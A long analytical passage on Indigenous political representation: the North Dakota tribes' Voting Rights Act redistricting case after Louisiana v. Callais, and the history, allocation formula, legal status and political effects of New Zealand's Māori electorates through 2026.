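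By Welte's count, the tribes stood to gain two seats in the 141-seat legislature. Republicans had a large majority, so two seats would rarely decide a vote.

In May 2025 the Eighth Circuit reversed the ruling without deciding whether the map was fair. It held that tribes and voters could not bring such a suit. It had already ruled in 2023 that section 2 itself gives private parties no right to sue. The tribes had also relied on section 1983, an older civil rights law that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights, but the court ruled that they could not use it to enforce section 2. That left only the U.S. Attorney General able to enforce section 2 in the circuit's seven states. This was a major change because voters and advocacy groups have brought most section 2 suits, according to PBS's *Supreme Court sends closely watched Native American voting rights decision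 back*.

Opponents of private suits argue that the act names the Attorney General as an enforcer and does not clearly name anyone else. The National Constitution Center's *The next major challenge to the Voting Rights Act* reports that the tribes counter with a 1996 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed private suits under another section of the act. In July 2025, the justices put the Eighth Circuit's decision on hold, which kept the tribes' map in use while the Court considered a case from Louisiana.

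### *Louisiana v. Callais*

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided six to three on 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made suits under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act much harder to win. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a judge found that section 2 probably required one. The majority held that section 2 did not require the district, and that the district was therefore an unconstitutional use of race. Challengers now need evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

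The court kept the three *Gingles* conditions but added to them. Challengers may not use race in drawing the example maps they show a court, and those maps must meet the state's legitimate goals, including political ones. Challengers must also show that racial differences in voting go beyond party differences. Evidence of past discrimination now counts for much less.

Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, so Congress's power to enforce it does not extend to banning unequal results alone. He also worried that litigants would present complaints about partisan maps, which federal courts do not hear, as complaints about race. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* objects that Congress wrote the word "results" into section 2 precisely to cover more than intentional discrimination. The objection seems right, given the wording and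 history of the 1982 amendment.

The rule about party is a particular problem for Native voters. If a Native bloc reliably backs Democrats, a state can defend a map that splits the bloc by saying it targeted the party. In the case Welte heard, every candidate whom Native voters preferred had been a Democrat or an independent running against a Republican. One test suggested in *Callais* is to compare how racial groups vote within one party's primary, but a rural district may have too few non-Native Democrats for that comparison.

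On 18 May the justices set aside the Eighth Circuit's 2025 decision and told it to reconsider in light of *Callais*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians, et al., Petitioners v. Michael Howe* (2025). She pointed out that the case was only about who may sue, a question *Callais* had not addressed, and she would have ruled for the tribes. On 7 July the Eighth Circuit, in its *Judgment* (2026), threw out the tribes' 2023 victory because Welte had applied the old test.

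Benallie (2026) reported in *North Dakota tribes will re-argue their voter discrimination case* that the case was back in the trial court in September. The secretary of state, Michael Howe, has asked the court to end the case and remove the tribes' map, although he planned to use that map for the November 2026 election because it was too late to change. The tribes have asked to add claims that the legislature discriminated on purpose. They argue that a computer drawing random maps under the state's own rules would rarely separate the two reservations.

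That could be the kind of evidence *Callais* requires, but Welte's earlier findings will hurt the tribes' case. He wrote that legislators had sought the tribes' views and believed the legislature's map was lawful, and that it followed traditional criteria better than the tribes' plans did. Those findings did not matter much when the test was about results.

### What tribes can still do

Tribes can still sue under the Constitution, which does not depend on the dispute over section 2, but they have to prove that district lines were drawn because of race. They can also ask the Justice Department to sue, though that looks unpromising for now because the department argued on the winning side in *Callais*. Private section 2 suits remain possible under the harder test outside the Eighth Circuit's states. The Supreme Court has left open whether section 1983 allows such suits within those states,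 but in June it let stand a ruling against private enforcement of another part of the act. That part protects voters who need help because of a disability or because they cannot read or write (Wang, 2026, *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool to protect*).

Existing Native districts may be at risk too. Voters in North Dakota challenged subdistrict 4A, which covers the Fort Berthold reservation, as a racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment in the state's favour in January 2025, according to the American Redistricting Project. A similar challenge would probably have a better chance after *Callais*, because a state can no longer easily argue that section 2 required the district.

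State law is more promising in some places. Montana's courts have protected ballot collection, and Washington in 2019 and New Mexico in 2023 passed laws that make it easier to register and vote on reservations.

### Does influence provoke restriction?

North Dakota is the usual example because it passed a stricter voter identification law so soon after Heitkamp's win. No court found that legislators had aimed the law at Native voters, though a motive is easy to imagine. Republican legislatures across the country were passing identification laws at the time, including in states with few Native voters, so North Dakota might well have passed one even if Heitkamp had lost.

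Arizona's ban on ballot collection was not a response to the Navajo votes that helped Biden carry the state, since it came four years earlier. The trial court in *Brnovich* found that Don Shooter, an early sponsor of such a ban, had acted partly out of partisan self-interest after a close race in which he did badly among minority voters. But those voters were mainly Hispanic, and the court did not find that the legislature as a whole had intended to discriminate.

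In a broader study, *Jim Crow 2.0?*, Keith Bentele and Erin O'Brien (2013) examined restrictive voting bills in all 50 states from 2006 to 2011. States were more likely to propose these bills if minority turnout had risen, and more likely to pass them if Republicans held power and elections were becoming competitive. The study can't separate legislators' fear of minority voters from their fear of Democratic voters, and Native voters are too few in most states to have driven the pattern.

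The most direct reaction to Native influence came in San Juan County, Utah, where Native people are a slight majority. The old district lines packed them into one of three commission seats, until a federal judge found the lines unconstitutional and ordered new ones. Before the 2018 election, the county clerk struck Willie Grayeyes, a Navajo candidate, off the ballot, and another judge had to restore him. Grayeyes and another Navajo candidate won two of the three seats. A year later, opponents of the new commission proposed studying a change to the county's form of government, and voters narrowly rejected the proposal.

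In San Juan County, Native voters were a majority and stood to take control, but in state politics they can usually only add to one party's total, so how a state treats them depends heavily on which party governs. Washington and New Mexico made voting on reservations easier when Democrats held power and could expect to gain from higher turnout there.

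## How New Zealand's Māori electorates work

Every part of New Zealand lies in both a general electorate and one of the seven Māori electorates, where voters on the Māori roll choose their local member. Settler politicians created the first four Māori seats in 1867 as a temporary alternative for Māori, few of whom could meet the property qualification for voting. New Zealand dropped the qualification later that century but kept the seats. Since 1993 their number has depended partly on how many Māori choose the Māori roll, but parliament could still abolish all of them by a simple majority.

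### Four seats in 1867

Under the constitution that Britain gave New Zealand in 1852, men aged 21 and over could vote if they held enough property, such as freehold land worth £50. The rule did not mention race, but it required individual title, and Māori held most of their land in common as tribes or extended families. About 100 Māori voted in the first general election in 1853, according to NZHistory, a government history site. Some others qualified, but officials discouraged them from registering or rejected them on technicalities, according to the official encyclopedia Te Ara. In 1859 the British government's lawyers confirmed that communal ownership did not count.

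Most settlers were content with this because Māori were still a majority in the early 1850s and could have outvoted them in many North Island districts. The constitution also allowed for districts under Māori law and authority, but no government ever set one up. Many Māori had little interest in the settlers' parliament and preferred to deal with the governor or build their own institutions.

The wars of the 1860s persuaded some politicians that Māori should be represented in parliament. Donald McLean, a Māori-speaking member of parliament, argued that Māori paid £45,000 a year in tax and owned three-quarters of the North Island, so parliament should not be closed to them. His bill became the Maori Representation Act 1867. It created three Māori seats in the North Island and one for the whole South Island, and let all Māori men aged 21 and over vote for them without a property test, 12 years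 before settler men could vote without one. The seats were to last five years, by which time politicians expected Māori to own land individually and vote with everyone else.

Some members supported the bill because they hoped that Māori with seats in parliament would be less likely to fight the government, and some wanted to reward the tribes that had fought on its side. The Act excluded men convicted of treason, and the first Māori members all came from tribes that had supported the Crown or stayed neutral. Moon (2013), in *'A Proud Thing To Have Recorded'*, adds less generous motives, such as weakening Māori independence movements and reassuring British officials who were uneasy about land confiscations. Moon doubts that the seats did much to bring peace.

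A dispute between settlers strongly influenced the number of seats. Gold rushes had enlarged the South Island's population and given it more members. North Island politicians wanted to restore the balance by creating four Māori seats, three of them in the north, and having Europeans fill them. South Island politicians insisted that the new members be Māori. According to Te Ara, they also demanded that Māori reserves in Dunedin, with their accumulated rents, go to the Otago provincial government. *Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* links the low number of seats to southern members' refusal to accept more than three new ones in the north.

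That ruled out a fair share of seats for Māori, nearly all of whom lived in the North Island. Moon suggests the Act could be seen as a way to give Māori a presence in parliament without influence to match their numbers. It is hard to tell how far settlers intended this, because limiting Māori to four seats also preserved the regional balance.

Āperahama Taonui, a prophet of the northern Ngāpuhi people, objected at once. "What are these four to do among so many Pakehas", he asked, using the Māori word for people of European descent. According to Te Ara, Ngāpuhi leaders wanted tribes to choose the members by consultation, and many chiefs had already picked Taonui for the northern seat. Officials used the European electoral system instead, the chiefs refused to take part, and Frederick Nene Russell won unopposed.

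Magistrates in other districts reported that Māori were indifferent to the new seats. One observer wrote that Māori did not understand how a member of one tribe could represent another. The first members also had trouble making themselves heard, because parliament worked in English and translated few of its papers.

### Seventeen seats on equal terms

A common estimate is that the four Māori seats represented about 60,000 people, while 250,000 settlers had 72 seats. The settlers therefore had one member for every 3,472 people, and Māori had one for every 15,000. At the settlers' rate, Māori would have had

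60,000 ÷ 3,472 = 17.3

or about 17 seats. If parliament had stayed at 76 members and shared them out by population, Māori would have had about 15. NZHistory gives a range of 14 to 16, and Moon says more than 20. Twenty would be right if there were 216,000 settlers instead of 250,000, and the settler population was growing so fast that a few years could make that difference. On any of these figures, Māori had less than a third of the seats their numbers called for.

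The number of Māori seats stayed at four for almost 130 years. Parliament extended the arrangement in 1872. In 1876 H. M. Rangitakaiwaho and 394 others petitioned for permanent seats in proportion to the Māori population, but parliament agreed only to make the existing seats permanent. In 1885 the native minister, John Ballance, promised Māori leaders that he would press for equal representation, but a year later he told them that parliament would not add any seats.

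In 1887, during a long economic slump, Harry Atkinson's government passed a law cutting the number of European seats from 91 to 70 to save money. Atkinson also planned to abolish one Māori seat, but gave up the idea after Māori members and some of their colleagues objected. The cut in European seats narrowed the gap in the number of people per seat. In 1887 there were 10,492 Māori for each Māori seat and 6,630 settlers for each European seat. By 1890 the figures were 10,468 and 8,952. They stayed close until rapid Māori population growth reopened the gap in the 1940s.

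By the 1986 census there were 404,778 Māori, who still had four seats. New general seats were being added for every 30,000 people. That rate would have given Māori 13 seats, although some Māori had moved to the general roll. Parliament had passed a law in 1975 to let the number of Māori seats vary, but repealed it the next year before it took effect.

Māori voters also had fewer safeguards. Europeans voted by secret ballot from 1870, but voters in the Māori seats had to declare their choice to an official until 1937. Māori electorates had no electoral rolls until 1949. From the 1890s until 1975, only people with one Māori and one European parent could choose between a Māori and a European electorate.

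### The Royal Commission and the 1993 law

In 1986 the Royal Commission on the Electoral System, an independent inquiry, recommended mixed-member proportional voting, or MMP. Under MMP, each voter has one vote for a local member and one for a party. The party vote determines each party's share of parliament. Most parties win some seats locally and fill the rest from their candidate lists.

The Commission advised abolishing the Māori seats if New Zealand adopted MMP. Under MMP, a Māori voter's party vote would count as much as anyone else's, wherever the voter lived, so parties would have reason to seek it and to put Māori candidates on their lists. The Commission also proposed exempting parties mainly representing Māori from the minimum vote needed to enter parliament.

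But the Commission saw value in the existing seats. *The Māori seats aren't the problem with MMP* (Jones, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that they provided Māori members who were "democratically accountable to Maori electors". The Commission also wanted Māori and the Crown to settle the constitutional position of Māori together.

The government's first draft of the MMP law left out the Māori seats. Māori organisations objected strongly, and parliament restored the seats before voters approved MMP in a 1993 referendum. The Electoral Act 1993 did not include the special threshold exemption for Māori parties. However, any party that wins an electorate, including a Māori one, receives its full share of seats even if it has less than 5 per cent of the party vote.

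The 1993 Act also allowed the number of Māori seats to change. It rose to five in 1996 and seven in 2002, and has stayed there since.

### How the formula gives seven

Stats NZ's *The mathematics of electorate allocation in New Zealand* (2019) explains the calculation, which has been the same since 1993. Its first step is to estimate the Māori electoral population, *M*:

*M* = *d* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *g*)

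Here *d* is the number of people of Māori descent in the census, and *m* and *g* are the numbers of enrolled Māori on the Māori roll and the general roll. In the 2018 calculation, *m* was 268,407 and *g* was 240,273, so 52.8 per cent of enrolled Māori were on the Māori roll. Multiplying that share by the 896,567 people of Māori descent gives 473,077.

The census count includes children and unenrolled adults, and the formula divides them between the rolls in the same proportion as enrolled voters. Having a young population therefore reduces the Māori share of the party vote but not the number of Māori seats.

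In the second step, the Government Statistician divides the South Island's general electoral population by 16, the number of general electorates the island has by law. The result is the South Island quota, the average number of people in each of those electorates. The Statistician then divides *M* by this quota to get the number of Māori electorates, rounding up only if the fraction is above a half. The figures for the 2026 election come from Stats NZ's *Report of the Government Statistician to the Representation Commission* (2025).

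| Step | 2018 census | 2023 census |
|---|---|---|
| South Island general electoral population | 1,047,321 | 1,120,593 |
| South Island quota (divided by 16) | 65,458 | 70,037 |
| Māori electoral population | 473,077 | 520,569 |
| Māori electoral population divided by the quota | 7.23 | 7.43 |
| Māori electorates | 7 | 7 |
| Average population of a Māori electorate | 67,582 | 74,367 |

The 2023 calculation nearly produced an eighth Māori seat. The seat count before rounding would have passed 7.5 if the Māori electoral population had been about 4,700 larger. Each enrolled Māori voter accounts for roughly 1.7 people in the formula, so fewer than 3,000 voters moving from the general roll to the Māori roll would have been enough. Because the count was rounded down to seven, the average Māori electorate has about 6 per cent more people than a South Island general electorate.

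People of Māori descent can choose to be on the Māori roll or the general roll. According to the Electoral Commission's *Māori enrolment*, the choice determines their parliamentary electorate and local council voting area. Everyone has one electorate vote and one party vote, whichever roll they are on. Until 2023 Māori voters could switch rolls only during a set period every few years, but now they can switch at any time except shortly before an election. In 2026 the deadline for switching was 6 August.

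In April 2026, 2,370 people switched to the Māori roll and 2,659 left it, according to the Electoral Commission. But Tukaki (2026) reported in *#election2026* that the roll had gained almost 15,000 voters since the 2023 election.

These later gains did not count towards the 2026 seats because the calculation used the rolls as they stood on 1 April 2024, according to the Electoral Commission's *Working out how many electorates there should be*. Te Pāti Māori argues in *Govt Bill Will Suppress Māori Voters* that the Māori roll has had enough people for an eighth seat since January 2025. By August 2026, almost 55 per cent of enrolled Māori were on the Māori roll. With the same census figures and quota, that share gives about 7.65 seats, which rounds up to eight.

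In 2026 the government introduced a bill to review electorate boundaries every two parliamentary terms instead of after each five-yearly census. As introduced, the bill also delayed the next review until 2032, according to The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026). The government's reason was that it is replacing the five-yearly census with annual data, most of which it already holds. The delay would keep the number of Māori seats at seven for two more elections. The Spinoff estimates there would be about 16 if every eligible Māori voter were on the Māori roll.

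### The case for a single roll

Opponents of the Māori seats argue that citizens of a democracy should vote on the same roll, whatever their ancestry. Parliament created the seats because a property test kept Māori from voting, and that test was abolished long ago. Winston Peters, leader of the nationalist party New Zealand First, calls the arguments for a separate franchise "irrelevant". David Seymour, leader of ACT, a smaller right-wing party, says a separate roll creates division (Oliver, 2026, *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*).

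Some Māori politicians made a similar case much earlier. In 1887 James Carroll, who then held a Māori seat, said he would rather abolish special representation than see it reduced, provided Māori had the same voting rights as Europeans. He later held European seats for 26 years, and in 1905 he told parliament that Māori would be better represented on a single roll.

Māori also no longer need the Māori seats to enter parliament in large numbers. Of the 36 members of Māori descent in the preliminary 2026 results, 29 won seats outside the Māori electorates. Those 29 make up more than a fifth of parliament, slightly above the Māori share of the population. The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (2026) reports at least nine newcomers among the 36.

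Frederick Pirani, a member of parliament in the early 1900s, argued that separate seats discouraged Pākehā members from taking an interest in Māori matters. Figures in *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang* (Farrar, 2026) support him. Farrar, a pollster, used provisional results to calculate what would have happened if everyone on the Māori roll had voted in general electorates. National, the main party on the right, would probably have lost nine seats, with four more at risk. In East Cape, its 16-point lead would have become an 18-point deficit.

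The estimate is rough, because abolishing the Māori seats would also add general electorates and change their boundaries. Under MMP, a party that loses an electorate can usually replace it with a list seat. But the local member may lose their job, so members in places like East Cape would have a strong personal reason to listen to Māori voters.

ACT has more recently argued for abolishing the Māori seats because of overhang seats, the extra seats parliament gains when a party wins more electorates than its party vote would justify. Te Pāti Māori won four overhang seats in 2026, and National won six. Seymour blames the Māori seats for the problem but admits that abolishing them would not fully solve it. This is the weakest argument for abolition, because parliament could change the overhang rules without changing the Māori seats. Jones notes that several reviews have recommended such rule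 changes and that other countries with MMP have dealt with overhangs in various ways.

### The case for keeping the seats

Supporters of the seats object to describing them as a racial privilege. They argue that because the Crown made the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori political communities, the descendants of those communities have a relationship with the state that other New Zealanders do not. In their view, the seats are one of the few formal expressions of that relationship in parliament, and the Crown should not remove them without Māori agreement. Te Pāti Māori goes further and says that the Crown would have no authority to govern without the seats.

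The treaty does not mention seats in parliament, and settlers designed the seats without Māori consent, which complicates the treaty argument. Some supporters of Māori self-government might prefer a separate Māori assembly. But the seats are hard to dismiss as something settlers imposed, because Māori petitioned within a decade of their creation to make them permanent and fought to keep them in 1993, and more than half of enrolled Māori now choose to use them.

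The other main reason for keeping the Māori electorates is that they guarantee Māori voters a voice. Parties choose and rank their list candidates, so list members who defy their party may lose their place at the next election. Voters on the Māori roll elect the members for the Māori electorates and can vote them out. The number of members of Māori descent does not measure this kind of accountability. Seymour and Peters are both of Māori descent, and both want a vote on whether to abolish the seats. Members of Māori descent outside these electorates depend on parties and voters whose priorities may change, whereas the Māori electorates will return members chosen by Māori voters as long as the law stays the same.

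The equality objection was much stronger when most Māori had to vote in separate seats and had too few of them. Today Māori voters can choose either the Māori or the general roll, and the formula makes the average populations of Māori and general electorates as equal as rounding allows. Voters on the Māori roll do not get an extra vote. It is hard to show that the present roll gives other citizens less than a fair share of representation, though someone could still object on principle to any electoral roll based on descent.

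The number of Māori members in parliament is good evidence that Māori would not disappear from it without the Māori seats. It does much less to address the concern about accountability, which the Royal Commission also recognised. Abolition would probably give Māori voters more influence over general electorate members in some regions, but they would lose the certainty of choosing seven members of their own.

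### A simple majority

The Māori seats have weaker legal protection than the general ones. Section 268 of the Electoral Act 1993 entrenches several parts of the electoral law, including the voting age, the secret ballot and the division of the country into general electorates. Parliament can change these only with the votes of three-quarters of all members or a majority in a national referendum. Section 45, which creates the Māori electorates, is not entrenched, so a simple majority of the members voting could repeal it.

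Section 268 also protects the definition of the general electoral population. New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026) lists that definition, which excludes the Māori electoral population, among the reserved provisions. The usual view is still that a simple majority is enough to abolish the Māori seats, because parliament could repeal section 45 without rewriting the definition, though one could argue that abolishing them would change the meaning of an entrenched rule.

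Section 268 does not protect the Māori seats, and the protection it gives other provisions is not absolute. Parliament did not entrench section 268 itself, so a simple majority could repeal it and then change anything it protects. Governments have respected the rule by convention, and one that broke it could expect a serious political fight.

In January 2026 the Green Party announced a bill to entrench the Māori electorates. Under parliament's rules, a proposal to require a special majority in future must itself pass by that majority. If the Greens want a three-quarters rule, they will need three-quarters of members to vote for it, and the parties opposed to the seats can easily prevent that.

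ACT and New Zealand First favour a binding referendum on the seats, although the law does not require one. Seymour has suggested November 2027. National has not made a referendum a priority but has not ruled it out, according to Rātana's *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?* (2026). In a national referendum, the majority would decide whether the minority kept its seats. If people of Māori descent cast about 14 per cent of the votes, as in 2023, and all voted to keep the seats, a majority for keeping them would also need the votes of about 42 per cent of other voters.

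## What Māori seats and votes have won and lost

Members for the Māori seats have sat in parliament since 1868, but they have only occasionally been able to decide who governs New Zealand or whether a law passes. When they could, they often gained less than might be expected from the seat count, because they had no other party to turn to. Some of their larger gains came from governments that did not need their votes.

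### Rātana and Labour

Tahupōtiki Wiremu Rātana was a farmer who became famous as a faith healer at the end of the First World War. By the 1930s about a fifth of Māori belonged to the church he founded. Many of them were poor, had little land, and thought the existing Māori members of parliament did little for people like them. In 1928 Rātana turned to politics and set out to win all four Māori seats for his followers.

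Eruera Tirikatene won the first seat in a 1932 by-election, and Rātana's son Haami Tokouru won the second in the 1935 general election. Labour came to power at that election with 53 of the 80 seats, so it did not need either man's vote. In April 1936 Rātana met the new prime minister, Michael Joseph Savage, and pledged his movement's support. He gave Savage several objects symbolising Māori grievances, including a potato for lost land and a broken watch for broken promises. The two members joined Labour, which held all four Māori seats by 1943 and kept them for 50 years.

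Labour raised relief pay for unemployed Māori to the general rate, lent money for Māori housing, and included Māori in its 1938 social security scheme, although officials often paid them smaller pensions. Labour had promised everyone a welfare state, so Māori might have gained much of this without an alliance. But it never met the Rātana movement's central demand, to write the Treaty of Waitangi into law, even though more than 30,000 people had signed a Rātana petition asking parliament to do so. In 1945 a parliamentary committee recommended hanging copies of the treaty in schools.

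### Two majorities that rested on Māori seats

In the 1946 election Labour won 42 seats and National 38. Labour won all four Māori seats and the parties split the other 76 evenly, so some National supporters complained of a "Māori mandate". The Speaker, a Labour member, voted only to break ties, which left Labour with 41 votes to 38. If two of the four Māori members had voted with National, the government would have lost the vote 40 to 39.

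Māori made some gains in this parliament. Peter Fraser, the prime minister, took charge of Māori affairs himself. The government replaced the word "native" with "Māori" in official use, and in 1948 it appointed Tipi Rōpiha as the first Māori head of the Māori affairs department. A larger gain, annual payments to the Waikato tribes for land confiscated in the 1860s, became law shortly before the election, so the close result can't explain it. Labour did not add Māori seats, though the Māori population was growing quickly and Labour would almost certainly have won them.

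The four members could have brought down the government, but only by helping National into office, which neither they nor most of their voters wanted. Fraser could therefore count on their votes without offering much in return. A party with only one possible partner has less leverage than one would expect from its seat count.

Labour won the 1957 election by 41 seats to 39, again with all four Māori seats. In 1960, more than 150,000 people signed a petition against the national rugby team's tour of South Africa, which excluded Māori players because of South Africa's racial policies. Walter Nash, the Labour prime minister, refused to intervene. The tour went ahead, and the Māori members did not bring down the government over it.

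By contrast, Labour had 55 of 87 seats after the 1972 election and could have governed without any Māori seat. Yet Matiu Rata, who held Northern Maori, became minister of Māori affairs and in 1975 persuaded his colleagues to create the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates claims that the Crown has breached the treaty. At first it could consider only new breaches. In 1985 another Labour government with a secure majority let it consider breaches going back to 1840, and its inquiries helped lead to settlements worth more than NZ$2 billion. Protest outside parliament, such as the 1975 march against the loss of Māori land, helped make the case. But it is hard to find a gain of similar size that Māori members won by threatening a government.

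### New Zealand First's sweep in 1996

Labour lost its hold on the Māori seats after its economic reforms of the 1980s put many Māori out of work. New Zealand First, which Winston Peters founded after leaving National, won one of the four seats in 1993 and all five in 1996, at the first election under MMP. It then had 17 of the 120 seats in parliament, while National had 44 and Labour 37. Unless National and Labour worked together, neither could form a majority without New Zealand First.

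Peters negotiated with both sides for about two months and then chose National, though many Māori voters had expected his party to remove National from office. Peters became deputy prime minister and treasurer, and Tau Henare, who held the Te Tai Tokerau seat in the far north, became minister of Māori affairs. The party also won free doctors' visits for children under six, which helped Māori families along with others.

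New Zealand First got its bargaining position from its share of the party vote, not from the Māori electorates. Under MMP, its 13 per cent entitled it to 17 seats however many electorates it won. Māori voters contributed to that share, but winning the five Māori electorates affected only who filled the seats. Its negotiators therefore answered to a much larger group of voters than Māori.

The five Māori electorate members became important in their own right in August 1998, when the coalition broke up. Four of them left New Zealand First and kept supporting National, which needed them because it and its ally ACT had only 52 votes combined. Some of the four held ministerial posts, but they had no party behind them and little support left in their electorates. In 1999 Labour won every Māori electorate, of which there were now six.

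The sweep may have helped Māori more by showing Labour that it could lose their votes than by putting New Zealand First in government. Labour's first budget after returning to office included a programme called Closing the Gaps, aimed largely at Māori disadvantage. Labour dropped the name within a year, after opponents attacked the programme as special treatment.

### The foreshore and seabed

In 1997 eight tribes in the Marlborough Sounds, at the top of the South Island, asked the Māori Land Court to declare that the foreshore and seabed there were Māori customary land. The foreshore is the strip between high and low tide, and the seabed lies beyond it. The local council's handling of permits for marine farms had frustrated the tribes. Most people had assumed that the Crown owned the area.

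In June 2003 New Zealand's Court of Appeal unanimously ruled, in *Ngāti Apa v Attorney-General*, that the Māori Land Court could hear the tribes' claim to the foreshore. The judges reasoned that when Britain acquired sovereignty, it took the country subject to the property rights Māori already had. Those rights lasted until Māori gave them up or parliament clearly extinguished them, and no law had done so. The court overruled a 1963 decision to the contrary. It did not decide who owned the foreshore, and the judges warned that the tribes might find ownership difficult to prove.

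Helen Clark's Labour government announced within days that it would legislate for Crown ownership. Many New Zealanders feared losing access to beaches, and National encouraged the fear. In January 2004 its leader, Don Brash, gave a speech against what he saw as special privileges for Māori, and National rose 17 points in one poll. The Waitangi Tribunal held an urgent inquiry and found that Labour's policy breached the treaty. In May at least 15,000 people marched to parliament to oppose the policy. By then Labour stood to lose more votes from non-Māori if it retreated than from Māori if it went ahead.

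Tariana Turia, a junior minister who held the Te Tai Hauāuru electorate, refused to support the bill. She resigned from parliament, won back her seat in July with more than 90 per cent of the vote, and co-led the new Māori Party with Pita Sharples.

Parliament passed the Foreshore and Seabed Act in November 2004 by 66 votes to 54, with New Zealand First voting for it. Labour still had the other six members for Māori electorates. If all six had voted against the bill, the result would have been 60 to 60, and a tied vote fails. So the members Māori voters had elected could have stopped a law that most of those voters opposed. They would have had to defy their party and vote with National, which opposed the bill because it thought the bill gave Māori too much.

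The Act made the Crown owner of the foreshore and seabed, except for areas already in private title. Māori could no longer ask a court to recognise customary ownership. A group could seek protection for particular customary activities. It could also seek a finding that it would have had a claim to the land without the Act, but this led only to talks with the Crown or a reserve. In 2005 the United Nations committee on racial discrimination concluded that parts of the law discriminated against Māori.

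### The Māori Party's agreement with National

The Māori Party won four of the seven Māori electorates in 2005 and five in 2008, but neither time was it essential to forming a government. After the 2008 election, National had 58 of 122 seats and needed four more votes for a majority. ACT, with five seats, was willing to provide them. National's leader, John Key, also offered an agreement to the Māori Party, whose five votes would mean he did not have to depend on ACT for every bill.

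Sharples became minister of Māori affairs and Turia also became a minister, both outside the cabinet. National promised to review the 2004 Act. It also put aside its policy of abolishing the Māori seats and agreed not to remove them without Māori consent. In 2010 New Zealand endorsed the United Nations declaration on indigenous rights, which Labour had voted against in 2007. Also in 2010, Turia launched Whānau Ora, a programme that funds health and social services for whole families, often through Māori providers.

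In return, the party supported National's budgets, including one that raised the sales tax from 12.5 to 15 per cent. The increase was hard to defend in some of the country's poorest electorates. Hone Harawira, the member for Te Tai Tokerau, left the party in early 2011, partly because of the law that was to replace the 2004 Act.

That law, the Marine and Coastal Area (Takutai Moana) Act 2011, ended Crown ownership. Nobody now owns the public foreshore and seabed, and Māori groups can again go to court. To win "customary marine title", a group has to show that it holds an area according to Māori custom and has used and occupied it exclusively since 1840 without substantial interruption. A group with title can refuse permission for many new developments and owns some minerals, but not petroleum, gold, silver or uranium. It can't sell the area or keep the public out.

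The bill passed by 63 votes to 56, with ACT, Labour and the Greens opposed. Had the Māori Party's four remaining members voted against it, it would have failed by 60 to 59. This is one of the clearest cases of Māori electorate members casting the deciding votes for a law they had sought. They won repeal and a way back to court, but not the chance of ordinary ownership that the 2003 ruling had left open. Harawira and many others thought the new test was so strict that few tribes would meet it.

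The Māori Party won more than a party with 2.4 per cent of the party vote normally would, and more than Labour's Māori members had in 2004. In 2017, when it had only two members, it supplied votes for changes to planning law that National's other allies opposed. In return, tribes gained a right to negotiate agreements with councils about their part in planning. These gains from bargaining were small compared with the budgets the party supported, and its voters seem to have thought so. It fell to three seats in 2011 and two in 2014, and lost them all to Labour in 2017.

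In 2025 a National-led government tightened the 2011 settlement's test for customary title, and some groups that had already won in court had to argue their cases again.

### Six seats in opposition

Te Pāti Māori, as the Māori Party now calls itself, returned to parliament in 2020 with two members and won six of the seven Māori electorates in 2023. 1News' *National needs NZ First to form government* (2023) reported that two of the six, Tāmaki Makaurau and Te Tai Tokerau, came only with the final count, at Labour's expense. In Scoop's *Te Pāti Māori Celebrate Most Successful Election Result In History*, the party called the 2023 result the best in its history. High turnout does not explain the result, since the Electoral Commission's *Official results for the 2023 General Election* put turnout among enrolled voters in the Māori electorates at 68 per cent, slightly lower than in 2020.

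The six seats gave Te Pāti Māori no say over the government. Scoop reported that National and ACT had 59 seats between them and needed 62, and that New Zealand First's eight seats took them past that number. Te Pāti Māori had almost as many members as New Zealand First, but only New Zealand First could complete a majority that its partners wanted. In early 2024 the new government abolished the Māori Health Authority, which Labour had set up two years earlier to plan and buy health services for Māori.

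### The Treaty Principles Bill

Many New Zealand laws require officials or courts to take account of the "principles" of the treaty, which judges and the Waitangi Tribunal have worked out case by case. ACT wanted parliament to define them. Under its Treaty Principles Bill, governments would have full power to govern, everyone would be equal before the law, and Māori would have different rights from other people only where a treaty settlement provided for them. The bill would have taken effect only if voters approved it in a referendum.

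National and New Zealand First did not want ACT's Treaty Principles Bill to become law. ACT had won under 9 per cent of the party vote, but National could not govern without its 11 votes in Parliament. So in the 2023 coalition agreement, National promised to support the bill through its first vote and send it to a committee. That was enough to start a national argument about the treaty that lasted more than a year.

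At the first vote in November 2024, Hana-Rāwhiti Maipi-Clarke of Te Pāti Māori tore up her copy of the bill and led a haka, a Māori ceremonial dance, in the chamber. Parliament later suspended her for seven days and the party's two leaders for 21. Five days after the vote, a march from the top of the North Island reached parliament, where police estimated the crowd at 42,000. The committee received about 300,000 written submissions, about 90 per cent of them against the bill. On 10 April 2025 parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11.

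Christopher Luxon, National's leader and the prime minister, had said months before the march that his party would vote the bill down, so the march did not turn National against it. The march probably made it harder for him to change his mind, and it may have discouraged National from agreeing to anything similar again. According to *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders* (Tahana, 2026), several National members have complained in private about what the bill did to the party's reputation among Māori. The bill lost by 112 votes to 11, so the Māori electorate members' votes did not affect the outcome.

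### The votes on Māori wards

Some councils have Māori wards, in which voters on the Māori roll elect their own councillors. Labour let councils create these wards without a local referendum. The coalition brought the referendums back in 2024. As a result, 42 councils that wanted to keep wards they had created without a referendum had to hold one in October 2025.

Māori wards received more than 400,000 votes in favour, almost twice the number against, according to provisional results reported by Te Ao Māori News (2025). Yet voters rejected the wards in more than half of the councils that held referendums. Support was strong in large centres such as those around Wellington, but the extra votes there could not save wards elsewhere, and many of the defeats were narrow. In Ōtorohanga, a rural district in the Waikato, the wards lost by 1,264 votes to 1,123, so 71 people could have reversed the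 result by changing sides. The margin was about 600 votes in Whanganui and almost 900 in Waikato District. The rejected wards will disappear at the next local elections, in 2028.

Everyone on a council's electoral roll could vote on whether Māori should keep their own seats, whichever roll they used for parliament. Where Māori were a minority, they needed support from many non-Māori voters to keep them.

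### A hung parliament in 2026

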